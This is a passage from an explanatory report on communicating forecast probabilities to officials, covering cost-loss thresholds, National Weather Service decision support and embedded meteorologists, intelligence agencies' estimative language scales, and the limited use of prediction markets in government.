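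The answers come from one town, which can't represent a whole country, but they match those of the professional forecasters, who worked with probabilities every day and still disagreed about which event the forecast described. The result also suggests a simple remedy, which is to state the place, the period and the amount of rain in the forecast. That might help a listener who doesn't know whether the forecast refers to his street or his county, whereas lessons in statistics won't. The amount matters because 0.01 inches barely wets a road, and an engineer who worries about flooded underpasses needs the probability of much heavier rain, which the standard forecast didn't include.

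### The cost-loss rule

Even a listener who understands the event still has to decide whether 30% is high enough to act on. The cost-loss rule, a standard tool in meteorology, gives the answer in its simplest form. Suppose that protecting against rain costs C whether or not the rain comes, and that if it does come, protection prevents a loss of L. Someone who protects pays C. Someone who waits loses L with probability p, which comes to pL on average. Protecting is cheaper when C < pL, or

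p > C/L

The action threshold is the ratio C/L, where L is only the damage that protection would prevent. If a flood would do $100,000 of damage and sandbags would prevent $60,000 of it, L is $60,000. The rule has the same form as the break-even probability on a fourth down, where the coach also compares what he risks with what he stands to gain.

Two officials might receive the same forecast of a 30% chance of heavy rain. The first manages a county depot and can pay $20,000 to move equipment off low ground, which would prevent $100,000 of damage, so her ratio of cost to loss is 0.2. The second runs an outdoor concert and can pay $50,000 to move it indoors, which would prevent a $100,000 loss, so his ratio is 0.5. If they don't act, each would lose $30,000 on average, which is more than it would cost her to act but less than it would cost him.

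The first official should protect, because protecting costs her $20,000, which is less than the expected loss of $30,000. The second should go ahead outdoors, because protecting would cost him $50,000. On seven such occasions in ten it doesn't rain, and the first official has moved the equipment unnecessarily. On the other three it rains, and the second official loses $100,000. Neither result shows that the decision was wrong, although a local newspaper may criticize it.

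If a briefing officer had replaced the forecast with "heavy rain is unlikely", the first official would probably have left her equipment where it was. If the officer had said "prepare for heavy rain", the second would have moved indoors at needless expense. Even a fixed scale of words, such as the ones intelligence agencies use, would work for both officials only if it had boundaries at 20% and 50%.

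### Why the same forecast is worth more to some people

The rule also shows how much money a set of forecasts can save. Imagine a rainy season of 100 days, with heavy rain on 30 of them. A forecaster says 10% on 60 days, and it rains on 6 of them. She says 30% on 20 days, and it rains on 6. She says 90% on the other 20, and it rains on 18, so her forecasts are perfectly calibrated. For simplicity, suppose the two officials face the same choice every day.

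Without forecasts, both officials know only that it rains on 30% of days. The first protects every day, since 30% is above her threshold, and spends $2.0 million. The second never protects and loses $3.0 million. With forecasts, she protects on days with a 30% or 90% forecast, and he protects only on days with a 90% forecast. The table gives their total costs, including their costs if the forecasting office announces only "rain" or "no rain".

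| What the officials receive | Cost to the first official (threshold 20%) | Cost to the second official (threshold 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | $2.0 million | $3.0 million |
| "Rain" on the 90% days only | $1.6 million | $2.2 million |
| "Rain" on the 30% and 90% days | $1.4 million | $2.6 million |
| The probability | $1.4 million | $2.2 million |

Knowing the probability saves the first official $600,000 and the second $800,000. Each yes-or-no message serves one official as well as the probability does but costs the other money. An office that issues such messages chooses a threshold for everyone who hears them, even if it doesn't intend to.

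The same forecasts are worthless to some people. If protection costs $5,000 and prevents a loss of $100,000, it is worthwhile even on the 10% days, so the official protects every day, as she would have without a forecast. If protection costs $95,000, it isn't worthwhile even on the 90% days, so she never protects.

Better forecasts may not help either. Suppose the forecaster learns to divide her 90% days into ten at 80% and ten at 100%, and remains perfectly calibrated. Her Brier score improves slightly, from 0.114 to 0.112, but neither official in the table changes any decisions. An improvement is worth money to them only if it moves some forecasts across their thresholds. In Murphy's terms, the forecasts have gained quality but not value.

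The rule simplifies real decisions. It assumes that the official can put both quantities in the same units, which is hard when the loss is measured in lives. It also assumes a single form of protection, but a city can call in extra staff at a low probability, cancel events at a higher one and order an evacuation only when a storm is nearly certain. A needless evacuation may also make people less willing to leave next time, which raises C by an amount nobody can calculate exactly.

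The official's own losses may also differ from the public's, like those of a coach who fears blame. If the official counts the criticism he would face for letting rain ruin the concert as another $150,000 of loss, his ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and he would now move the concert at a 30% chance of rain. He is using the forecast, but his behaviour still fits Hanson's view that agendas come before accuracy.

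### From forecasts to decision support

Few emergency managers have written down their costs and losses, and they have no time to do so during a hurricane. They may also receive a timely warning and not know what to do with it. In August 2011, winds from a thunderstorm brought down a stage at the Indiana State Fair, killing seven people and injuring 58. Officials had about ten minutes' notice of the storm but did not evacuate.

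The Weather Service had already begun to change its approach. In *Restructuring the National Weather Service*, Louis Uccellini, its director at the time, explained that the service's 2011 strategic plan set the goal of providing "impact-based decision support services" to partners at every level of government. This support links a forecast to its likely effects and to the recipient's choices. A forecast might give a 60% chance of eight inches of snow by six in the morning. Decision support would add that the heaviest snow is likely to arrive as the buses leave their depots, and that the school district has to decide by midnight whether to close. Uccellini argued that better forecasts have value only if the service can connect them to people who make decisions.

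Warning coordination meteorologists do part of this work. Federal law requires them to work closely with state, local and tribal emergency agencies to prepare for and respond to disasters. They may also help a state agency plan how to make better use of the service's forecasts.

The service also briefs officials, but an official may receive too many briefings. The service has 123 forecast offices, and a hurricane can cross the territory of several in a day. Melissa Huffman, who leads its regional operations centre in Fort Worth, explains in *Multi-State Coordination and Embedded Support for State and Federal Partners* that when sources conflict, officials spend their time reconciling them instead of acting. The service therefore holds internal calls before each briefing so that state and federal officials hear one account.

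Advice can conflict even when every forecast is right. The usual advice is to shelter from a tornado on the lowest floor but to escape a flood by going higher. When Hurricane Ian brought both dangers to the Tampa area in September 2022, the local weather office told emergency managers and journalists that it might leave out the lowest-floor advice where a flood warning was also in force. Better probabilities would not have resolved the conflict, because someone still had to consider what a family would do on hearing both warnings.

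For hurricanes, the service also produces colour-coded threat maps that allow for forecast error and show a "reasonable worst-case scenario". Under the cost-loss rule, such a map suits an official with a low threshold, whose precautions cost little compared with the loss they would prevent. It is less suitable for an official whose precautions are expensive relative to that loss, since a reasonable worst case is by design more severe than what will probably happen. The map therefore includes a judgment about thresholds, as a yes-or-no forecast does.

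The service has been producing more probabilities for officials to interpret. In the early 1970s, Murphy and Winkler noted that rain was the only part of the public forecast with a probability. In *From Vision to Value* (2026), a presentation to state emergency managers, the current director, Ken Graham, lists "fully probabilistic grids", dated April 1, among the service's recent achievements. A grid gives a separate forecast for each small square of the map.

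### Two storms in New York

In *Impact-Based Decision Support Services and the Socioeconomic Impacts of Winter Storms* (2020), the economist Jeffrey Lazo and colleagues tried to measure what decision support achieves by comparing two snowstorms in New York City, one in December 2010, before the new approach, and one in January 2016, after it. They looked at flight cancellations, power cuts and how quickly transport recovered, and took the comparison as evidence that decision support had reduced the disruption.

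Comparing the two storms is a sensible start, but it can't show that decision support was the cause. The 2010 storm began the day after Christmas, when many travellers were away from home and many workers were on holiday. The 2016 storm did most of its damage on a Saturday in January. New York had a different mayor by then, and five years to learn from angry complaints about unploughed streets in 2010. Forecasts had also improved. If officials acted earlier in 2016, they may have had better advice, or the same kind of advice about a storm that forecasters saw coming sooner.

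Flight cancellations and power cuts are imperfect measures of whether a briefing helped. An airline that trusts a forecast may cancel flights a day ahead, which can raise the number of cancellations but leave fewer passengers stuck at the airport. However good the briefing, power cuts depend heavily on the wind and on how wet the snow is, since wet snow weighs down branches and lines.

A stronger study would cover dozens of storms in many cities, compare places that received decision support with similar places that did not, and account for how good each forecast was. Major snowstorms are rarer than fourth downs and differ more from one another, but twenty or thirty years would provide enough of them to learn something.

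### Specialists in emergency centres

The most direct form of decision support places a meteorologist with the officials running a disaster response. The National Weather Service has long sent staff to emergency operations centres for short periods, and its instruction (2024) sets out when a deployment counts as highly complex, for instance when it involves several forecast offices and may draw national media coverage. Graham wants to make the arrangement permanent, with "embedded" specialists working full-time alongside the officials they advise, including in quiet weather, when the two sides can get to know each other.

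Sean Miller has worked with Hawaiʻi County in this way since June 2024. Days before Hurricane Lala hit the island in August 2026, he was in the county's emergency centre helping officials plan and write public messages. Mayor Kimo Alameda said Miller's precautions "were stronger than we were getting from the Honolulu office", and that Miller was right. The storm caused flash floods and two people died, according to Big Island Now's *In Hawaiʻi County’s Emergency Operations Center, officials rely on weather information* (2026).

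Miller knew how the storm might behave around the island's mountains, and the county may well have prepared better because of him. But an adviser who always urged stronger precautions would also look right after every bad storm, and people would soon forget the times when nothing happened. To tell whether Miller's judgment was better than that, someone would have to record his advice each time and compare it with what followed. The mayor also valued Miller partly for saying something different from the forecast office, which is in tension with Huffman's aim that the service speak with one voice.

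A meteorologist working alongside officials can also help when the forecast is wrong. *Trump cuts derail plan to put meteorologists on front line of disasters* (Harvey, 2025) reports that in April 2023 the nearest forecast office lent one to Virginia Beach for a music festival. Everyone expected a thunderstorm at worst, but the strongest tornado on record in the city damaged more than 100 homes. The meteorologist helped to spot it in time for officials to evacuate the festival, and nobody died. Plainer wording would not have fixed the forecast. The city benefited from having an expert watching the sky, close to the person who could order an evacuation.

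The city's emergency director, Dave Topczynski, then hired a private weather company because he wanted more help than the local office could provide. Praise is easy to give, so his willingness to pay is better evidence that he found the advice useful, but it doesn't show how much harm such advice prevents.

Graham's plan grew out of cases like these. Brian LaMarre, who worked on it before he retired, told Harvey that the aim was to make specialists available to at least 69 sites: the 50 state emergency centres, the ten regional headquarters of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and nine Coast Guard districts. The first specialist at a state centre started in Virginia in November 2024, and two months later Graham called the results an "absolute game changer". He planned to use 2025 as a test year and to have many specialists in place by 2033.

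The Trump administration froze federal hiring on January 20, 2025. Over the following months, the National Weather Service lost about 600 people to layoffs and early retirement, roughly 15% of its staff according to CBS News' *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data* (2026). It had already picked a meteorologist to work at the Texas emergency agency but left the post empty after the freeze. On July 4, floods in central Texas killed at least 135 people.

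The evidence connecting the empty post to the deaths is weak. The state agency had its own meteorologists and was in regular contact with the Weather Service. Harvey cites reports that leaders in Kerr County, where most of the victims died, missed meetings with state officials in the days before the flood, slept through its start and took hours to send alerts through the county's warning system. A specialist at the state centre might have pressed them harder, but would still have been advising the state, and the worst failures were in the county.

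Later that summer the service received permission to hire about 450 people. By June 2026 it had hired about 274 and hoped to add around 150 more by the end of September, according to *National Weather Service in 'transition' as hurricane season begins* (Harvey, 2026). It still had over 300 fewer staff than at the start of 2025, and most of the new jobs were entry-level. This makes the embedding plan harder, because a newcomer can't easily tell a governor's staff that they are underestimating a storm. The shortage also limits temporary help, since LaMarre says an office has to be fully staffed before it can lend anyone out.

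Even so, the plan has restarted. In March 2026, Kentucky's governor introduced a specialist, Jon Wilson, at the state's emergency centre. *Kentucky EOC now staffed with dedicated National Weather Service meteorologist* (Czar, 2026) describes Kentucky as one of the first states to have one. Hawaiʻi now has forecasters in similar roles on Maui and Oʻahu, and another starts on Kauaʻi this year. A 2026 National Weather Service job notice, *Physical Scientist/Hydrologist/Meteorologist*, advertised ten posts for "emergency response specialists", mostly in state capitals, at salaries from $106,437 to $161,313. The duties include advising emergency managers, helping to run exercises and staying at work while the public evacuates.

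The 69 sites are still far from full coverage. Huffman divides the states into those with a specialist in place, those expecting one within 60 to 90 days, and those with a post planned but no date, along with a few that have only a fire specialist so far. Work on the nine Coast Guard posts is under way.

How quickly the gaps close will depend on money and politics. Two measures that address staffing are not yet law. The first, a weather bill that the Senate passed unanimously on November 10, 2026 and sent to the House, would require a five-year staffing plan and shield certain forecasting and warning posts from hiring freezes, according to *Senate moves to strengthen NOAA forecasting with $2.9 billion proposal* (Skinner, 2026). The second, a draft Senate budget for 2027, would add $6.5 million for hiring at the service, according to *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents*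 (Gerard, 2026). At the advertised salaries, that would pay for between 40 and 61 specialists if the service spent all of it on them, but its forecast offices also need staff.

Because the roll-out is slow, some states will have a specialist for several years while others wait, so researchers could compare how quickly officials in each group act on similar warnings. They would have to allow for differences between the groups, since the first states may be those that most wanted a specialist or were hit hardest by bad weather. Kentucky, for example, had 15 federally declared weather disasters in the six years before Wilson's appointment. The posts that the 2025 freeze left empty would allow a fairer comparison, because the freeze was unrelated to local weather or to how much a state wanted help, but there were very few of them.

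## Intelligence: tying words to probabilities

Intelligence agencies in the United States and Britain kept words such as "likely", whereas the Weather Service asked its audience to get used to numbers. The agencies eventually fixed the range of probabilities that each word covers. These standard phrases are called estimative language. The idea of standardizing them began with a misunderstanding about Yugoslavia and took about half a century to become a rule.

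### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951, the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of whether the Soviet Union's allies would invade Yugoslavia that year. It called an attack "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The policy planning head was startled, because he and his staff had taken it to mean much lower odds.

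In *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 essay for a classified CIA journal, Kent recalls asking the other board members what odds they had meant by the phrase they agreed on. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20, the same range that Tetlock gives for "a distinct possibility". Using numbers would have exposed this disagreement of up to 60 percentage points before the estimate went out.

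A similar misunderstanding may have affected the invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, recount that the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in a written report that it had "a fair chance". General David Gray, who wrote the report, thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. Gray still regretted the wording in 1977. Nobody can know whether Kennedy would have called off the invasion if he had seen the number.

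### Kent's scale and the poets

Kent and his colleague Max Foster, a lawyer, tried to give each phrase a fixed meaning. They first listed 11 phrases and attached odds to them, but decided that intelligence was rarely good enough for such fine distinctions. For their second scale, they started from the odds and used only five steps between impossibility and certainty. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned adjectives in front of it, which ruled out "serious possibility".

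On Kent's scale, "we believe" and "likely" each meant about 75%, so a reader who took "we believe it is likely" literally would multiply the two and get 56%, even though the writer had only wanted to sound modest. Kent also worried that calling something "unlikely" would make readers too dismissive of a 30% chance of an important event, but he could suggest only that the analyst write a longer sentence.

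Kent called his opponents "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". One poet accused him of giving language a bogus precision. The poets liked phrases such as "may well", which Kent considered a fudge because they hint at odds without stating any. But he accepted one of their points, that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the analyst expresses it.

Kent had hoped for an agreed vocabulary, with a chart at the back of every estimate, but he gave up on the idea. One obstacle was that nobody wanted to tell the director of the CIA that he had just written a forbidden phrase into the text. A preface to a later copy of Kent's essay says his efforts to quantify judgments "did not prevail".

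Kent failed to get standard terms for probability adopted, but an act of Congress later led to them. According to the National Intelligence University, the September 11 attacks and a flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons led Congress to pass a 2004 law requiring reviewers to check whether intelligence reports express uncertainty properly. A 2007 directive applied the law, and its 2015 replacement made a list of terms compulsory. This history counts against the claim that a good translator is enough to get a tool adopted, because Kent was senior and persistent and had a workable scale, but his colleagues could ignore him.

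### The current scales

The American scale is part of *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as Directive 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Later amendments to the directive concern training and the handling of complaints, and leave the scale unchanged. The British scale, the Probability Yardstick, appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). Britain's Defence Intelligence developed the first version in the early 2000s and has used the yardstick's language in its public updates on the war in Ukraine, as a UK government news story explains.

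| Kent (1964) | US Directive 203 | UK Probability Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% |
| | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% |
| | | Realistic possibility: about 40% to just under 50% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | |
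| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% |
| | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% |
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to just under 100% |

The American and British scales don't match. An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. Kent would have banned the second phrase. The British scale also has gaps between its ranges, so an analyst who thinks the chance is exactly 50% has no term for it and must choose one for a lower or higher range.

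On the American scale, the computer security specialist's 12% chance of a blackout becomes "very unlikely", as would a 6% or 19% chance. Suppose the minister's action threshold for paying for backup controls is 10%. She should pay at 12% and not at 6%, but she would read the same phrase in both cases.

### Likelihood and confidence

Both countries separate the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence, which describes how good the basis for the estimate is. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and anyone can say so with high confidence. An analyst relying on one informant of doubtful honesty might also give a 50% chance that a remote factory is making weapons. More research won't change the estimate for the coin, but a single photograph could move the estimate for the factory to 5% or 95%. An official who can wait before acting on the factory estimate therefore has a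 good reason to do so.

British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. The UK government tells them to consider their sources, how rigorously they have examined those sources, and how complex and changeable the situation is. They add a note on what remains uncertain and, where appropriate, what would reduce the uncertainty. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a hurried reader of "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" might remember only the word "high".

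The distinction between probability and confidence is hard to maintain. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) observes that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define confidence. US intelligence agencies' 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the presidential election included a scale of probability terms, but its key judgments used none of them. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had "moderate confidence". Readers couldn't tell whether the NSA thought the claim was less likely to be true or thought the evidence was weaker.

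### The daily briefer

The US president has a daily briefer, an intelligence officer who presents the President's Daily Brief, a short collection of the agencies' most important reports. The briefer explains the wording, answers the questions he or she can, and takes the rest back to the analysts. How much they talk depends on the president, since some prefer to read the brief and others to discuss it.

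A briefer can correct a misreading immediately, as Kent did when the planning chief asked him about Yugoslavia. But a different member of the board might have answered "20%". A briefer who doesn't know what probability the analysts had in mind can only offer a personal reading of the phrase, which the president may mistake for the analysts' own.

Few officials get this much attention. *More Art than Science* from War on the Rocks describes 20 minutes with a senior policymaker as "an incredible luxury" and says that intelligence reports have to make sense to someone reading them between meetings. Its example of what the extra time can achieve is from 1940, when R.V. Jones, a young British intelligence officer, joined a meeting about the radio beams that German bombers used to find their targets. He could tell from the discussion that some people there hadn't understood the problem. When Winston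 Churchill asked him about a detail, Jones offered to start from the beginning instead, and spoke for about 20 minutes.

Nobody had asked about the confusion Jones noticed, so a written report could not have corrected it. However, the story comes from his memoir, and he was explaining a technology, which may be easier than explaining a probability. Researchers would struggle to measure how much presidential briefers help, because the briefers' conversations are secret.

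### How readers interpret the phrases

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several reviews which found that each person interprets a word like "likely" fairly consistently, but that interpretations differ widely between people. (Other studies cast doubt even on the consistency.) The resulting misunderstandings are hard to notice because the word seems clear to each reader. Expertise in forecasting doesn't remove the problem. The psychologist Barbara Mellers asked superforecasters, the top 2% of participants in a large forecasting tournament, what probabilities the terms in Directive 203 could plausibly mean. She told a National Academies workshop that their ranges were on average twice as wide as the official ones.

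Publishing the official ranges helps only if people look at them. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested this with sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has its own scale of terms. Some participants could click a link to the scale, while others saw the range in brackets after each term. Those given the link clicked it only one time in eight. Participants' interpretations agreed with the scale 27% of the time with the link and 40% with the brackets.

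Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar experiment with Directive 203. They recruited 924 members of the public, just over half from Australia, and showed each person eight sentences from US intelligence reports. One group saw only the words. A second could click to see the table of ranges, a third could hover over a term to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets. All participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the reports' writers meant.

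The researchers measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. If someone thought "very unlikely" meant 1–15%, the overlap with the official 5–20% was 10 percentage points. The two ranges together covered 19 points, so the agreement score was 10/19, or 53%. Agreement averaged 32% for people who saw only the words and 66% for those who also saw the official ranges in brackets. The clickable table and the mouse-over made much less difference.

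This measure penalizes people for being precise. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% is entirely within the official range of 55–80% but scores only 60%. Mandel and Irwin (2021) reanalysed the data in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, calculating what share of each reader's range lay inside the official one. This reader would then score 100%. Agreement rose to 51% with words alone, about 60% with the table or the mouse-over, and 82% with brackets. The ranking of the formats stayed the same, and "unlikely" was still the term people understood worst.

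The result for brackets partly reflects the design, because those participants could copy the numbers they were shown. Brackets are still the best option for an agency that wants to keep its words, but the design suggests that the agreement came mostly from the numbers. Participants also had no decision to make, so the experiment can't show whether better agreement leads to better choices.

Another approach is to fit the scale to how people already use the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, asked people how well different probabilities fitted each phrase, then set the boundary between two phrases at the probability that fitted both equally well. Readers understood the resulting scales better than those of the IPCC and the US and British agencies. The UK government says that academic research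 also informed its own ranges. But readers disagree about what the phrases mean, so any boundary will differ from where some of them would put it.

The errors also follow a pattern. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that readers interpret terms as closer to the middle of the scale than the writer intended, so they take "very likely" to mean something less likely and "very unlikely" to mean something more likely. Budescu and colleagues suspected that political views also affected how people read statements about the climate. If so, officials can interpret a vague phrase in the way that suits their agenda.

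### What rounding to seven phrases costs

Even a reader who has memorized the scale gets less information than the analyst had. Friedman and colleagues measured the loss using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. The 380 questions were about events such as elections and nuclear tests. The researchers replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its range, so that 62% became 67.5%, the midpoint of "likely", and then recalculated the Brier scores.

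They tried four ways of expressing probability: the terms in Directive 203, an earlier scale of seven equal ranges, three confidence levels, and phrases such as "we assess", which mean only that something is more likely than not. The table shows how much the average Brier score worsened.

| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 203's seven ranges | 0.7% | 6.1% |
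| Seven equal ranges | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three confidence levels | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two ranges ("we assess") | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The largest percentages look dramatic because superforecasters' scores were already close to zero. If one of them gives a coup a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, the squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.0004. If an editor changes the forecast to "we assess that there will be no coup", readers know only that the probability is below 50%. Using the midpoint of that range, 25%, makes the squared gap 0.0625, or 156 times as large. Directive 203 does better than the seven equal ranges because its lowest range stops at 5%, whereas the lowest of the equal ranges would group this forecast with one of 14%.

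For the average forecaster, a 0.7% loss is tiny, about 0.001 on a typical Brier score of 0.15. An agency might accept that in exchange for reports that people will read. But the loss falls mainly on the best forecasters, whose judgments the agency would most like to preserve. Brier scores also don't show whether rounding changes a decision.

Forecasters who had an hour's training, worked in teams or answered more questions could usefully divide the probability scale into more steps. Education and skill with numbers made little difference once the researchers accounted for accuracy.

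The forecasters were volunteers, though, and they made their predictions an average of 76 days before a question closed. The results can't show that the difference between 60% and 65% means anything for an event ten years away. Nobody in the tournament used the phrases, so the study measures the loss from rounding, not any effect words might have on an analyst's thinking.

### How numbers affect officials

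Critics of numeric probabilities fear that numbers make guesses look scientific and encourage reckless decisions. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 national security officials, mostly US military officers at about the rank of colonel. Each read one or more fictional proposals and rated, on seven-point scales, their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information. Some saw the probabilities in words and others as percentages.

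In one scenario, the Islamic State is holding three American aid workers in Syria. In one version, the hostages are "likely" to be at a certain compound, special forces are "very likely" to be able to rescue them if they are there, and a raid is "unlikely" to harm civilians. The other version gives these chances as 65%, 80% and 35%. A group of 199 officials saw only this scenario. Their average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while their average support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers.

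The numbers therefore made this group more cautious, the opposite of what the critics feared. One possible reason is that people can multiply percentages. The chance of a successful rescue is 65% of 80%, or 52%, which sounds much worse than "likely" followed by "very likely". Another possible reason is that a 35% chance of harming civilians is harder to dismiss than an "unlikely" one, as Kent had predicted. The study didn't test either explanation.

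The other 208 officials considered three scenarios, including a drone strike and aid to a foreign army. Across all three, numbers lowered support by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. The effect was larger and clearer among 1,458 members of the public who took the same survey online. So there is good evidence that numbers don't make officials reckless, but the evidence that they make officials more careful comes mainly from the hostage scenario. Caution isn't always right, since hostages may die while officials wait.

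Numbers worked less well for people making estimates. The same 208 officials answered 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or a set of seven phrases. Those who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse on average. They chose extreme values more often, perhaps because someone who is nearly sure starts from 100% and comes down only to 95%, whereas "very likely" covers probabilities as low as 80%.

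Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because the researchers had to decide what probability each phrase stood for. Under other reasonable assumptions, the gap shrank to between 6% and 11%. It also came mostly from the weakest estimators, and among the better half of the officials it was too small to distinguish from chance. Training may help the other half. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found that two minutes of training significantly improved national security officials' judgments in a study with 1,894 participants.

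### "20%" or "1 in 5"

A translator who keeps the number can still choose how to write it. Some people find "1 in 5" easier to grasp than "20%" because it calls to mind cases they can count. Kent used both forms, explaining that "unlikely" meant roughly a 25% chance, or one in four. Frequencies are particularly useful when one probability depends on another, because the reader doesn't have to multiply. In 100 raids like the one in Syria, the hostages would be at the compound in 65, and the soldiers would bring them out alive in 52 of those.

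Frequencies suit events that happen often, such as rainy days. They are more awkward for events that can happen only once, because the reader has to imagine a set of similar situations and may reasonably ask what those situations have in common. Frequencies can also make risks harder to compare, since 1 in 12 is a smaller risk than 1 in 8 even though 12 is the larger number. The experiments with officials compared words only with percentages, so they don't show whether frequencies would work better in a briefing.

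### The case for words

The usual argument for words is that numbers suggest a precision that analysts don't have. The UK government gives this as its reason for using words, since most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data. In 2015, the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance except greater conviction.

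The tournament provides a partial answer. Rounding the forecasts made them worse, so the differences between nearby numbers were not only noise. Mellers told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision can be real, but that broad categories discard the beliefs of "the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters". An unsure analyst can also write "between 10% and 20%", which is no more precise than "highly unlikely" on the British scale and doesn't require the reader to look anything up.

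A better argument for words is that numbers are easily separated from their caveats, while a phrase like "remote chance" at least reminds the reader that someone made a judgment. Kent's office once had to produce tables, with almost no evidence, showing how a foreign power might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material. It printed a red warning across them in case someone detached them from the text.

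Many readers also prefer words, and an estimate is of no use if a minister's office sends it back as too technical. Printing the range in brackets is an easy compromise, because readers who dislike numbers can skip it.

Nobody can score forecasts made in vague words, and Mellers argues that analysts can't improve without scores. A fixed scale helps because a scorer can give each phrase the midpoint of its range, but only when analysts use the scale. In the 2017 assessment of Russian interference, analysts printed the scale but wrote their main conclusions without it.

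## Why accurate forecasts go unused in government

American intelligence agencies paid for two systems that gave probabilities as exact percentages, while their analysts were learning to write "likely" for anything from 55% to 80%. Hardly anyone who wrote intelligence reports used the systems. In *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) asked 25 national security professionals why. Their answers are a first test of Hanson's claim that officials put their agendas before accuracy.

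### Two American platforms

In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced a Policy Analysis Market that would let people bet on events abroad. Hanson had helped design it. Critics objected to betting on national security, and DARPA cancelled the market a day after announcing it (Mandel 2019, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*).

The intelligence agencies tried again in 2010 with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which ran on a classified network. Participants traded points instead of money, to avoid conflicts of interest. The market drew an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, and its funding ran out in 2020.

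Between 2010 and 2015 the agencies' research arm, IARPA, also funded the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. The project used prediction polls, in which people state probabilities directly and an algorithm combines them, giving more weight to people who have forecasted well before. Polls are easier to use than markets because participants don't have to learn to trade.

One interviewee estimated that finished intelligence reports cited the prediction market 10 to 20 times over its entire existence. No interviewee knew of a report that cited a prediction poll.

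No agency took on the market permanently. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint assessments, managed it at first and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that their job was to develop new methods and that someone else should run the finished ones. Other projects ended similarly. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) lists 14 US forecasting programmes begun since 1994, nine of which lasted five years or less. Research programmes are supposed to end, but someone has to take over what they produce, and some of these were not designed for a particular user. Defence officials call the gap between a working prototype and a tool that somebody will pay to run the "valley of death".

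### How accurate the forecasts were

Ignoring these forecasts was a mistake only if they were better than what officials already had, and the evidence for that is weaker than is often claimed. The best amateurs in the tournament are often said to have beaten professional intelligence analysts by 30%. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (Institute for Progress, 2023), by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, traces this figure to an unpublished study that combined the amateurs' forecasts using a better method than it used for the analysts'. A fair comparison gave the amateurs an advantage of about 10%, which could have been due to chance.

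Comparing the prediction market with ordinary intelligence reports is harder because the reports seldom contain percentages. For a 2018 study, Stastny and Lehner divided the reports among five analysts, with some overlap, and had them estimate the probabilities the reports implied. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the market scored 0.188 and the reports 0.252. But the same analysts had first made their own forecasts, and Mandel calculated that these scored 0.194, almost level with the market. He also found that analysts whose own forecasts were less accurate tended to infer less accurate forecasts from the reports. The score of 0.252 may therefore reflect the difficulty of turning prose into probabilities more than the quality of the reports. Mandel concludes that the study neither confirms nor rules out an advantage for the market.

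Forecasters have also done worse than intelligence agencies. US agencies called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine "notable" in early December 2021, and later "very high". Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, gave an invasion less than a 50% chance until mid-February 2022, days before it began.

An official who relied on ordinary reports was therefore not obviously making a mistake. Still, the agencies had already paid for a second opinion about as good as their own, and it is odd that they used it so little.

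### What the officials said

Samotin and colleagues took five possible obstacles from earlier research and recorded which ones each interviewee mentioned. Most mentioned more than one.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
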